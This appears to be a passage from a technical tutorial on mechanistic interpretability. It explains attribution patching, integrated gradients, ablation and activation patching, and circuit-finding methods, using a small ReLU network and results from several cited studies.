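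Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' responses. Images generated to excite the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves, and rotating a photograph shifts the response from one detector to the next. The other three concern the connections between neurons. The incoming weights make sense as a way to detect curves, later neurons use the signal to detect things like circles and spirals, and weights set by hand can also detect curves.

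Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built that hand-set version in *Curve Circuits*. Its neurons approximate the trained ones' responses to drawn curves of various radii and orientations. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports that the hand-set version has around 50,000 parameters and that one of its creators set the weights without looking at the original network. It combines simple edge detectors into detectors for lines and early curves, then combines those into detectors for full curves. This was manageable because the same design works for every orientation, which Shah estimates cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

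Writing the weights from scratch is a demanding test, since a vague or mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. It shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but it does not rule out that the trained network does more, and there are signs that it does. Shah notes that the artificial version lacks the original's robustness to colours and textures, and Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that do not correspond to single neurons.

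### A puzzle with every weight public

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and challenged readers to work out what it did. Its staff had designed the network by hand, so every weight was a whole number, with no noise from training. The network took a short text and returned 0 for almost every input. The only guidance was a suggestion to start with the last two layers.

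Those two layers are readable by the methods above. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons, three for each of 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255). If v is a byte computed by the network and t is a target stored in the biases, the three neurons and their outgoing weights give

```
ReLU(v - t - 1) - 2·ReLU(v - t) + ReLU(v - t + 1)
```

This sum equals 1 when v = t and 0 when v is any other whole number. For example, when v = t + 1, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The output neuron adds the results for all 16 bytes and a bias of −15, which makes it an AND gate by the rule for gates. The network therefore checks whether a 16-byte number matches a stored one.

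The remaining question was how the network turned a text into those 16 bytes. Jane Street describes how one solver, a university student called Alex, traced connections through parts of the network for hours without finding a part he could understand. The network had about 2,500 layers of weights, or 2,721 according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent write-up. Alex then tried to have a computer solve the network as a system of equations, working backwards from the desired output.

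To make the system smaller, Alex merged neurons that only copied a value, combined neurons with identical inputs, and removed ReLUs that could never have an effect, like the one in a2. This reduced the system from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a solver for logical formulas. That solver got down to 20,000 variables and then stopped making progress.

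Alex then reasoned that the puzzle's designers must have chosen a function that nobody could run backwards. The obvious candidates were hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed-length number and are designed to be hard to reverse. A plot of the layer widths showed the same pattern 32 times, which suggested the kind of repeated calculation that hash functions use. He fed texts into the network, compared the values reaching the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same texts, and found that only MD5 matched.

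Following connections by hand became useful only after Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He compared the network with an ordinary MD5 program, matching neurons to the program's variables by looking for the same sequences of values, and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. The designers told him that they had not intended this. Although they had written every weight themselves, they were mistaken about what their network computed on long inputs.

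Alex could not reverse the hash function even after identifying it, so he hashed pairs of English words until one eventually matched the target. His first list, of 10,000 common words, was too short. The independent write-up gives the answer as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Its solution is to read the target from the biases and try phrases from the essay, without tracing any of the 2,719 layers before the last two.

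Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that a language model reading weights relied on the ends of a network in a similar way. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them. The model read the output weights of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, and correctly found that they separated four outputs (the vehicles) from the other six (the animals). When Ahmed reordered the outputs, the model still found the right groups but gave the wrong name to every output it interpreted, apparently because it had memorized the usual order. It also mistook three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

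Ahmed found no sign that the model traced the computation through the middle layers, though most of the tests were single runs. Takehi and colleagues had earlier reported that another model, GPT-6 Astra, could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play. As Ahmed points out, they told the model in the prompt what each input channel represented.

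## Measuring each connection's contribution on a given input

We calculate a connection's contribution on a given input by multiplying its weight by the activity of the sensor it comes from. The weights into a1 are the same for every input, but the sensors' activities change. On (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, only s1 and s3 send a1 a signal.

### Exact contributions before the ReLU

An aggregator's pre-activation is the sum of these products plus the bias, so the products account for it exactly. For a1 on (1, 0, 1, 0) they are:

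| Source | Weight | Activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −1 |
| Pre-activation of a1 | | | 1 |

Like the earlier products of weight and average activity, these contributions stay the same if we rescale a sensor.

With a ReLU, the contributions do not always add up to the activation. On (0, 0, 0, 0) the only contribution is −1 from the bias, but a1 is 0. On (1, 0, 1, 0) they do add up, but they no longer predict what happens when several sensors change. Fixing either s1 or s3 at 0 lowers a1 by 1, but fixing both at 0 also lowers it by only 1, because the ReLU stops it at zero. Each sensor looks responsible for the whole activation, since a1 needs both. Any method that gives each sensor a single number therefore needs a rule for dividing an effect that depends on sensors being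 active together.

### Estimating an effect from the gradient

The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the change we are interested in:

```
exact effect    M(a + δ) - M(a)
estimate        δ · ∂M/∂a
```

Here a is the neuron's activation, δ is the change in it, and M is the output as a function of that activation. Computing the exact effect requires intervening on each neuron, while one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. For a single connection, δ is the change in the signal one neuron sends to another. According to *SAGE* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection.

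In a ReLU network we can find the gradient by hand. We ignore any path from the neuron to the output that passes through an inactive neuron, multiply the weights along each remaining path, and add the products. On (1, 0, 1, 0), s1 reaches y_and through a1, so the gradient of y_and with respect to s1 is 1. The two paths from s1 to y_or cancel, so the gradient of y_or is 0.

| Input | Change | Output | Estimate | Exact effect |
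|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | s1 to 0 | y_and | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | s1 to 0 | y_or | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | s1 and s3 to 0 | y_or | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | s1 to 1 | y_and | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | s1 and s3 to 1 | y_and | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | s1 to 0 | y_or | 0 | −1 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | s1 to 0 | y_and | −3 | −2 |

On (1, 0, 1, 0), s1 helps to produce y_or even though its gradient is 0. The estimate is correct for a change to s1 alone, because s3 would keep y_or at 1, but it misses the joint effect of s1 and s3. It also misses their joint effect on y_and on (0, 0, 0, 0), where either sensor alone would bring a1 only up to its threshold. Better estimates for single neurons would not help in these cases, because the exact single effects are also 0.

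In the last two rows, the estimate is wrong even for a single change. On (2, 0, 0, 0), the gradients through a1 and a2 are opposite and cancel. But a1 switches off halfway as s1 falls to 0, and after that only the path through a2 matters. *AtP* (2024) reports that cancellation also makes attribution patching miss important neurons in language models, and proposes a modified backward pass to reduce the problem.

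Another error arises when a pre-activation is exactly 0, as it is for a1 on the eight binary inputs where one pair differs. The gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and software usually returns 0. On (1, 0, 0, 0), the estimated effect of raising s3 to 1 is therefore 0, but the change actually switches y_and on.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates for connections in a language model with the exact effects and found only a weak match (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. Even so, *SAGE* notes that the method could find circuits better than slower techniques did. Rough estimates can be good enough for selecting connections, which requires only a reasonable ranking.

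Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear functions later in the network rather than to the one at the neuron itself. The same is true in the example network, where a1 causes the errors in the estimates for s1. They correct the estimate with the second derivative of the output, which measures how the gradient changes and takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. This correction assumes smooth nonlinear functions. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, and the correction would leave every estimate in the table unchanged.

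Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors in many neurons' estimates have the same sign. They measured a sample exactly, shifted all the unmeasured neurons' estimates by the sample's median error, and used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in the language model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. In a small MLP we can measure every neuron exactly. The example network has five sensors, so this takes five extra runs per input.

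### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of small changes around one input, and larger changes may have a different effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x has no effect, but changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

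Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen starting point, the baseline, to the actual values. They defined it for a network's inputs. We can apply it to the sensors by treating them as the inputs of the later layers:

```
IG(s_i) = (s_i - s_i') · ∫ ∂y/∂s_i at s' + t·(s - s')  dt,   t from 0 to 1
```

s holds the actual sensor values, and s' is the baseline. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0) and an all-zero baseline, s1 and s3 both equal t along the line from s' to s, so a1 switches on when t passes 0.5.

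| Part of the line | a1 | Gradient of y_and | Gradient of y_or |
|---|---|---|---|
| t below 0.5 | inactive | 0 | 1 |
| t above 0.5 | active | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradients are the same for s1 and s3, and both sensors rise by 1, so each sensor gets an attribution of one half for each output. The two halves add up to 1, the actual value of each output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

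The halves depend on the baseline. If we start from the sensor values on (1, 0, 0, 0), s1 is already 1 and only s3 changes, so s3 gets all the credit for y_and. Neither sensor gets any credit for y_or, which is 1 at both ends. These credits correctly describe the effect of the second pair beginning to differ, but they are incomplete unless the baseline is reported with them.

Even with a fixed baseline, credit can be divided in different ways. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0), and the actual values are (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the numbers could change, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They argued for the straight-line path used by integrated gradients on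 the grounds that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to establish that the method is unique.

In practice, software averages the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a1 is active at three of them. Each sensor then gets 0.6 for y_and, so the total is 1.2, while the output is 1. A mismatch like this is a sign that we need more points.

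Several versions also exist for hidden neurons, and they can give different results. One common version moves a neuron from its baseline value to its actual value while the other neurons keep their actual values. On (1, 0, 1, 0), a1 stays active for the whole path of s1 because s3 stays at 1. Each sensor gets 1 for y_and and 0 for y_or. These are the exact effects of changing one sensor, so they no longer add up to the output.

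### Joining contributions into a graph

Once we know how much each sensor contributes to each aggregator, and each aggregator to an output, we can join the contributions into a graph for that input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure how much of the output passes along a connection by what they call attribution flow:

```
flow through s → a  =  (contribution of s to a / value of a) · contribution of a to the output
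```

On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), a2 contributes 2 to y_or and a1 contributes −1. Integrated gradients, with all-zero sensors as the baseline, attributes half of each aggregator's value to s1 and half to s3.

| Path | Flow to y_or |
|---|---|
| s1 → a2 → y_or | 1 |
| s3 → a2 → y_or | 1 |
| s1 → a1 → y_or | −0.5 |
| s3 → a1 → y_or | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 |

The contributions of the two paths from s1 sum to 0.5, which is the integrated gradient of s1. Unlike that single number, the graph shows that s1 both raises and lowers y_or. We can also extend the graph back to the inputs, where x1 supplies all of s1 and x3 supplies all of s3.

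A graph of a larger network has too many connections to read, so researchers usually delete those below a threshold. If we delete all flows smaller than 0.75 here, only the paths through a2 remain. They form a simple circuit for "at least one pair differs", but it outputs 2 instead of 1 because we deleted the correction from a1. Applying the threshold to absolute values, to keep large negative flows, would not prevent this error.

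Pruning can also remove many small contributions that matter together. A threshold of 0.5% of the output would delete 100 connections that supply 0.4% each, which together supply 40% of the output.

Some influences are missing from the graph even before pruning. The aggregator ReLU(1 − s1 − s2 − s3 − s4) is active when both pairs match. With a baseline of zero, all its sensors contribute 0 and its bias accounts for the whole activation, although the neuron is active only because the sensors are inactive. With a baseline in which s1 is active, s1 would contribute 1 because it is inactive on this input.

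### Neuron circuits in a language model

Arora and colleagues used these methods to trace individual MLP neurons in language models. They measured each neuron's activation before the MLP layer's output weight matrix mixed the neurons together, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those found using the layer's output. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were poor units for circuits and had turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the layer's output.

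They also changed the attribution method from integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes in their setup, to relevance patching (RelP), which takes one. For a given input, RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. It then multiplies the gradient of this simplified network by the change in each neuron's activation. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise each signal would be credited with the whole product.

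The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs per pattern. According to the abstract, about 100 neurons are enough to control the behaviour, while in the detailed results performance was near-perfect at about 200. At that size, the circuit almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing it almost eliminated the preference.

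With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still needed to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but RelP removed this difference. The comparison covers the size and performance of circuits on simple sentence patterns, so it does not show that neurons are as easy to understand as the features. RelP is also not always better than a plain gradient, since its average score tied with that of ordinary attribution patching on a benchmark that traces connections between larger parts of a model.

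RelP would also be a poor choice for the example network. For a ReLU neuron, the fixed number is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so RelP reduces to gradient times activation. On (1, 0, 1, 0), it assigns s1 and s3 zero contribution to y_or. The simplified network computes (s1 + s3) − (s1 + s3 − 1), so the s1 and s3 terms cancel and the whole output of 1 comes from the bias of a1. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP's contributions sum to the output, but the layers in their proof have no biases.

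Arora and colleagues' best-known example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next words, and excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset. From the 257 neurons the tracing returned, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

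To check the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is good evidence that those neurons carry the intermediate step. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker, because people chose fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, using their descriptions, and fitted them to groups that earlier work had proposed.

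The same methods can reveal a role that a neuron's description misses. Arora and colleagues traced the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One neuron contributed almost exclusively when the sum ended in 7, although its automatically generated description was about the format of years. The description was based on texts that activate the neuron, while the contributions show its role in addition problems.

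Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and it has even more connections. In the subject-verb task, a circuit needed about 100,000 of the connections between 1,000 neurons to reproduce just over 80% of the model's preference.

### Inferring connections from recordings

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced, uses neither gradients nor interventions. It records the activations on many inputs, then tries to predict each neuron as a weighted sum of the neurons in earlier layers:

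```
minimize  ||H - AᵀH||² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in A)
```

H holds the recorded activations, and A holds the weights of the predictions. The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so the method, a form of regression called the lasso, keeps only the connections that noticeably improve the predictions. This gives one circuit for a whole dataset. To explain a single input, we can multiply the weights by the activations on that input.

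In the example network, an ordinary linear regression of a1 on the sensors, over the sixteen binary inputs, gives s1 to s4 a weight of 0.5 each and a constant of −0.25. It identifies the four connections that matter, but the real weights are 1 and the real bias is −1. The estimates differ because the regression fits a straight line to a neuron that outputs zero until two sensors are active. It also can't detect s5, which never varies. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against reading the regression weights as exact causal effects, and use them only to decide which connections exist.

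CircuitLasso must be given the order of the layers. Without it, the method could easily link a2 to a1, since a1 equals ReLU(a2 − 1) on every binary input. The recordings must also include the important causes of each neuron, because two neurons that share an unrecorded cause can look connected. Yin and colleagues say this condition holds only approximately in language models. In GPT-2 small, they found a link from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which they attribute to the two often occurring in the same sentences.

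On 17 tasks with known circuits, CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.16 connections. A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients did slightly better, at 2.98, but took three times as long. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were connections it missed.

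## Testing neurons and connections by intervention

We can use weights, gradients and recordings to guess which connections matter. To test a guess, we change a neuron's value, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the new output with the old one. In a small MLP, each test takes only part of a forward pass, so we can test every first-layer neuron and every connection on every input of interest. Choosing the new value and how many neurons to change at once is harder.

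### Removing a neuron's signal

Ablating a neuron means removing its signal. To ablate a sensor, we run the network on an input and store the activations. We then replace the sensor's activation, keep the stored values of the other sensors, and recompute the aggregators and outputs. A neuron always passes on some number, even if it is 0, so we have to choose a replacement value. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: zero, the neuron's mean activation, and a value resampled from another input.

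| Method | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What does the network do if this neuron is silent? |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a dataset | Does it matter how far the neuron is from its average on this input? |
| Resample ablation | The neuron's value on a random input, over many draws | Does it matter that the signal comes from this input? |

The next table shows the results of applying all three to the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both outputs are normally 1. The resampling column gives averages over all sixteen binary inputs, and all the replacement values in a run come from the same input.

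| Sensors replaced | Zero: y_and, y_or | Mean: y_and, y_or | Resample: y_and, y_or |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 |
| s1 and s3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.44 |
| s1 to s4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Zeroing s1 turns off y_and but not y_or, which falls to 0 only if we also zero s3. Mean ablation replaces s1 with its average, 0.25, which makes y_and 0.25 too. No binary input gives s1 or y_and that value, so mean ablation puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

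The last row shows a more serious problem. The averages of the four sensors add up to 1, so mean ablation sets y_or to 1 on every input. It was already 1 on twelve of the sixteen inputs. Anyone who tested only those twelve would conclude that the sensors have no effect on y_or, although on binary inputs nothing else affects it.

Zero ablation can make the opposite mistake. Zeroing a sensor that always outputs 1 may change the output a great deal, although the sensor carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would leave the network unchanged.

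Resampling uses only values that the neuron takes on real inputs, but it can combine them with other neurons' values in ways that never occur. On (0, 1, 0, 0), s2 is active, so if the replacement for s1 is 1, both sensors for the first pair are active. No input can cause this, and it makes y_and 1 even though only one pair differs. We can avoid this by replacing s1 and s2 together with values from the same input.

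According to Seth and colleagues, changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. An ablation result therefore means little without a stated replacement value.

Averaging over inputs can also hide how a sensor works. Zeroing s1 lowers the average of y_and over all sixteen inputs from 0.25 to 0.125 and the average of y_or from 0.75 to 0.625. The drops are equal but come from different inputs. When s1 is active, zeroing it lowers y_and if the second pair also differs and y_or if the second pair does not differ.

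### Patching between two inputs

Activation patching takes the replacement value from an input we choose deliberately. We need a clean input, on which the network shows the behaviour we are studying, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. We run the network on both and store the activations.

We can then patch in either direction. To test whether the behaviour depends on the neuron's value, we insert the value from the corrupted input into a clean run and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test whether the value is enough to produce the behaviour when everything else stays corrupted, we insert the value from the clean input into a corrupted run and see whether the behaviour comes back. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising.

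With (1, 0, 1, 0) as the clean input and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the corrupted one, the results are as follows.

| Run | Patched sensors | y_and | y_or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | s1 to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | s1 and s3 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | none | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | s1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | s1 and s3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing s1 reveals its effect on y_and but not on y_or. Restoring s1 switches y_or on, but y_and stays off until s3 is active too. In general, removing sensors one at a time finds the inputs of AND-like units, which need all their inputs, while restoring them one at a time finds the inputs of OR-like units, which need only one.

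Both tests miss the inputs of some units. An aggregator that turns on when at least two of its three sensors are active will stay on if we silence one of three active sensors, and stay off if we activate one of three silent sensors. We have to change two sensors together to see an effect.

The number of possible joint tests grows quickly with the number of sensors. Five sensors form 10 pairs, while 20 sensors form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. Varying the input sometimes requires fewer tests, since removing s1 alone does switch off y_or on the input (1, 0, 0, 0). But this does not help when two sensors are always active together.

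The choice of corrupted input also determines what a test can find. Suppose we use (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs from the clean input only in the first pair. Restoring s1 alone now switches y_and back on, because s3 is active in both runs. For the same reason, patching s3 has no effect in either direction. The test identifies the sensor that carries the difference between the two inputs, but it can't show whether y_and depends on a sensor that both inputs activate.

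A corrupted input that leaves the answer unchanged is worse. On (0, 1, 1, 0), both pairs still differ, and y_and is 1, as it is on the clean input. But patching s1 alone into the clean run gives y_and = 0, which neither input produces, because the matching change in s2 is missing. Seth and colleagues warn against using such input pairs to find circuits, since there is no difference in the answer to trace. They use them to check whether a circuit's effect survives input changes that leave the answer the same.

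In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used restoration to test a description of a signal as well as its location. They gave the language model GPT-J an addition problem and a corrupted version with a different first number. They inserted the clean activations for that number into the corrupted run and measured how much the score of the clean answer rose, averaging over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. At the best layer, it rose by 8.34. They then inserted values calculated from a formula combining a straight line with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The score rose by 7.21, so the formula captured most of what the later layers used.

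We can test sensor labels the same way. We rejected the label "x1 is on" for s1 earlier, and it also fails this test. If we set s1 to 1 whenever x1 is 1, y_and changes from 0 to 1 on (1, 1, 1, 0).

### Patching a single connection

Patching a neuron changes the signal to all its consumers. Edge patching changes the signal to only one of them. If s is the neuron's value in the current run, s′ its value in the other run, and w the weight of the connection, we change the consumer's pre-activation as follows:

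```
new pre-activation  =  old pre-activation + w · (s' - s)
```

We then recompute that consumer and everything after it, while the neuron's other consumers keep receiving s. Setting s′ to 0 cuts the connection, just as setting its weight to 0 would.

On (1, 0, 1, 0), cutting the connections from s1 has these effects:

| Connection cut | a1 | a2 | y_and | y_or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
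| s1 → a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s1 → a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing s1 leaves y_or at 1, but cutting either of its two connections alone changes y_or. The connection to a2 raises the output by 1 and the connection to a1 lowers it by 1, so the effects cancel when we remove the whole neuron. If we tested only the whole neuron, we might leave s1 out of the circuit for y_or, whereas if we cut only the connection to a2, we would conclude that s1 was essential.

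Both descriptions of this result are correct. At the level of sensors, y_or stays on because s3 is enough to keep it on. Edge patching shows how the network achieves this redundancy at the level of connections, where the effects through a1 and a2 cancel.

In larger networks, a similar procedure called path patching separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. The sensors in the example network have only indirect effects, since all their signals pass through the aggregators. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers 14 to 18 affected the answer mostly through later layers, while layers 19 to 27 acted more directly on the output. They inferred that the earlier group builds a representation of the sum and the later group turns it into an answer. GPT-J has over 400,000 MLP neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so they used gradient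 estimates to decide which ones to study.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues turned the difference between the two directions of patching into a way of classifying connections. They distinguish AND gates, OR gates and a third kind, the ADDER gate, which has a larger effect with each input. They built a small model with the following formulas, where x is the sum of the incoming signals:

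```
AND      ReLU(x - 1)
OR       1 - ReLU(1 - x)
ADDER    ReLU(x)
```

The example network contains all three. If x is the sum of s1 to s4 and s5 is silent, a1 is ReLU(x − 1), a2 is ReLU(x), and y_or is 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Based only on whether it is active, a2 is an OR gate, but its value is a count, so it is an ADDER in this scheme.

Chen and colleagues classify connections by searching for a circuit twice. They first look for connections that change a clean run when corrupted, then for connections that change a corrupted run when restored. A connection that appears only in the first search is an AND connection, one that appears only in the second is an OR connection, and one that appears in both is an ADDER connection.

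They applied the method to GPT-2 small on the standard task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The nodes in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP layers rather than single neurons. For nodes with two incoming connections, they used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how strongly the node affected the model's predicted probabilities.

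| Connections kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sorting rule nearly guarantees this clear pattern, because two inputs have only four combinations and the searches in both directions already cover them all. The table is good evidence that the sorting works as intended, but much weaker evidence that language models are naturally made of gates.

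The method is more useful for finding connections that ordinary searches miss. Most existing searches only corrupt clean runs. A circuit chosen to be small and still reproduce the model's output must include every input of an AND or ADDER gate but only one input of an OR gate, so it can work well on its own and still be incomplete. On (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, a circuit that keeps s1 and omits s3 gives the right value of y_or, but removing s1 from the network leaves y_or at 1 because s3 still activates it.

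Greedy searches and gradient estimates fail differently on an OR gate with two inputs. A greedy search tests connections in order and deletes those that seem unimportant. It deletes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the circuit depends on the order of testing. A gradient estimate finds neither input, as we saw with s1, s3 and y_or, because it measures each one's effect with the other still in place.

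Chen and colleagues therefore combined the effects from both directions in each search. They measured completeness by removing the finished circuit from the model and testing what was left. The table gives the model's accuracy on the sentence task after they removed circuits with 1,000 connections. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

| Search method | Corrupting only | Restoring only | Both |
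|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (greedy search) | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP (gradient estimates) | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning (learned masks) | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the gain in completeness comes from restoration alone. However, circuits found only by restoration reproduced the model's behaviour less well, which is why both directions are worth keeping. The combined circuits reproduced it about as well as those found by corruption alone, and clearly better with EAP. The gain in completeness also varies with circuit size. For ACDC circuits with 100 connections, removing the circuit shifted the model's predictions by 0.62 with corruption alone and 0.64 with both directions, a difference well within the reported spread of 0.1.

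Completeness matters most when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues searched for and removed the circuits behind a model's harmful responses. The model's accuracy on a dataset of such responses fell from 92.74% to 29.17% with EAP, 31.44% with Edge Pruning, and 13.21% with the combined method. Backup connections would explain the difference, since an ordinary search can miss them.

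The circuits for the sentence task support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared their gates with the roles earlier researchers had assigned to the components. OR gates almost always received signals from components with the same role, while AND gates typically combined components with different roles. The number of connections of each type is harder to interpret because it depends on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of all three types, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER connections. The counts are also skewed if the corrupting search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, because ADDER connections that only the larger circuit includes then look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by giving both circuits the same number of connections.

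The three gates also do not cover every case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The example network could compute XOR with the output a2 − 2·a1, which is 1 if exactly one pair differs. Removing either s1 or s3 on (1, 0, 1, 0) changes this output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring either one on (0, 0, 0, 0). Both searches would label the two sensors as inputs of an ADDER, but changing them together has no effect on the output.

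### Ablations in a network for handwritten digits

Researchers had encountered the problem of joint effects in small MLPs years earlier. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses an approach from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. The team trained an MLP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, and an output for each digit. It classified 94.64% of the test images correctly.

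They removed each first-layer neuron in turn by setting its incoming weights to zero. This counts as zero ablation only because they trained the network without biases. With a bias b, the neuron would still output the constant ReLU(b), which is positive if b is positive.

| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy, in percentage points | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
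| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7% |
| 20 | 14.6 | Affected some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Affected mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Neuron 19 is the easiest of these to describe because removing it affects mainly one digit, but it is far from the most important. Removing neuron 3 improved performance on 5s, which suggests that its signal counted against the correct answer on some images, much as the connection from s1 to a1 lowers y_or.

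Removing neuron 6 or any one of three others made little difference, and the incoming weights of all four had barely changed from their random starting values during training. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks to see whether this pattern was general. Across the 400 first-layer neurons in those networks, removing a neuron tended to have a larger effect if its incoming weights had changed more, so the weight changes could be used to roughly estimate the effect of an ablation without performing it.

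They then removed neurons in pairs. With neurons 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly after either single removal. The effect of removing a pair exceeded the combined effects of removing each neuron alone by the most for neurons 4 and 16. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 points, while removing them separately raised it by only 3.14 and 0.45 points.

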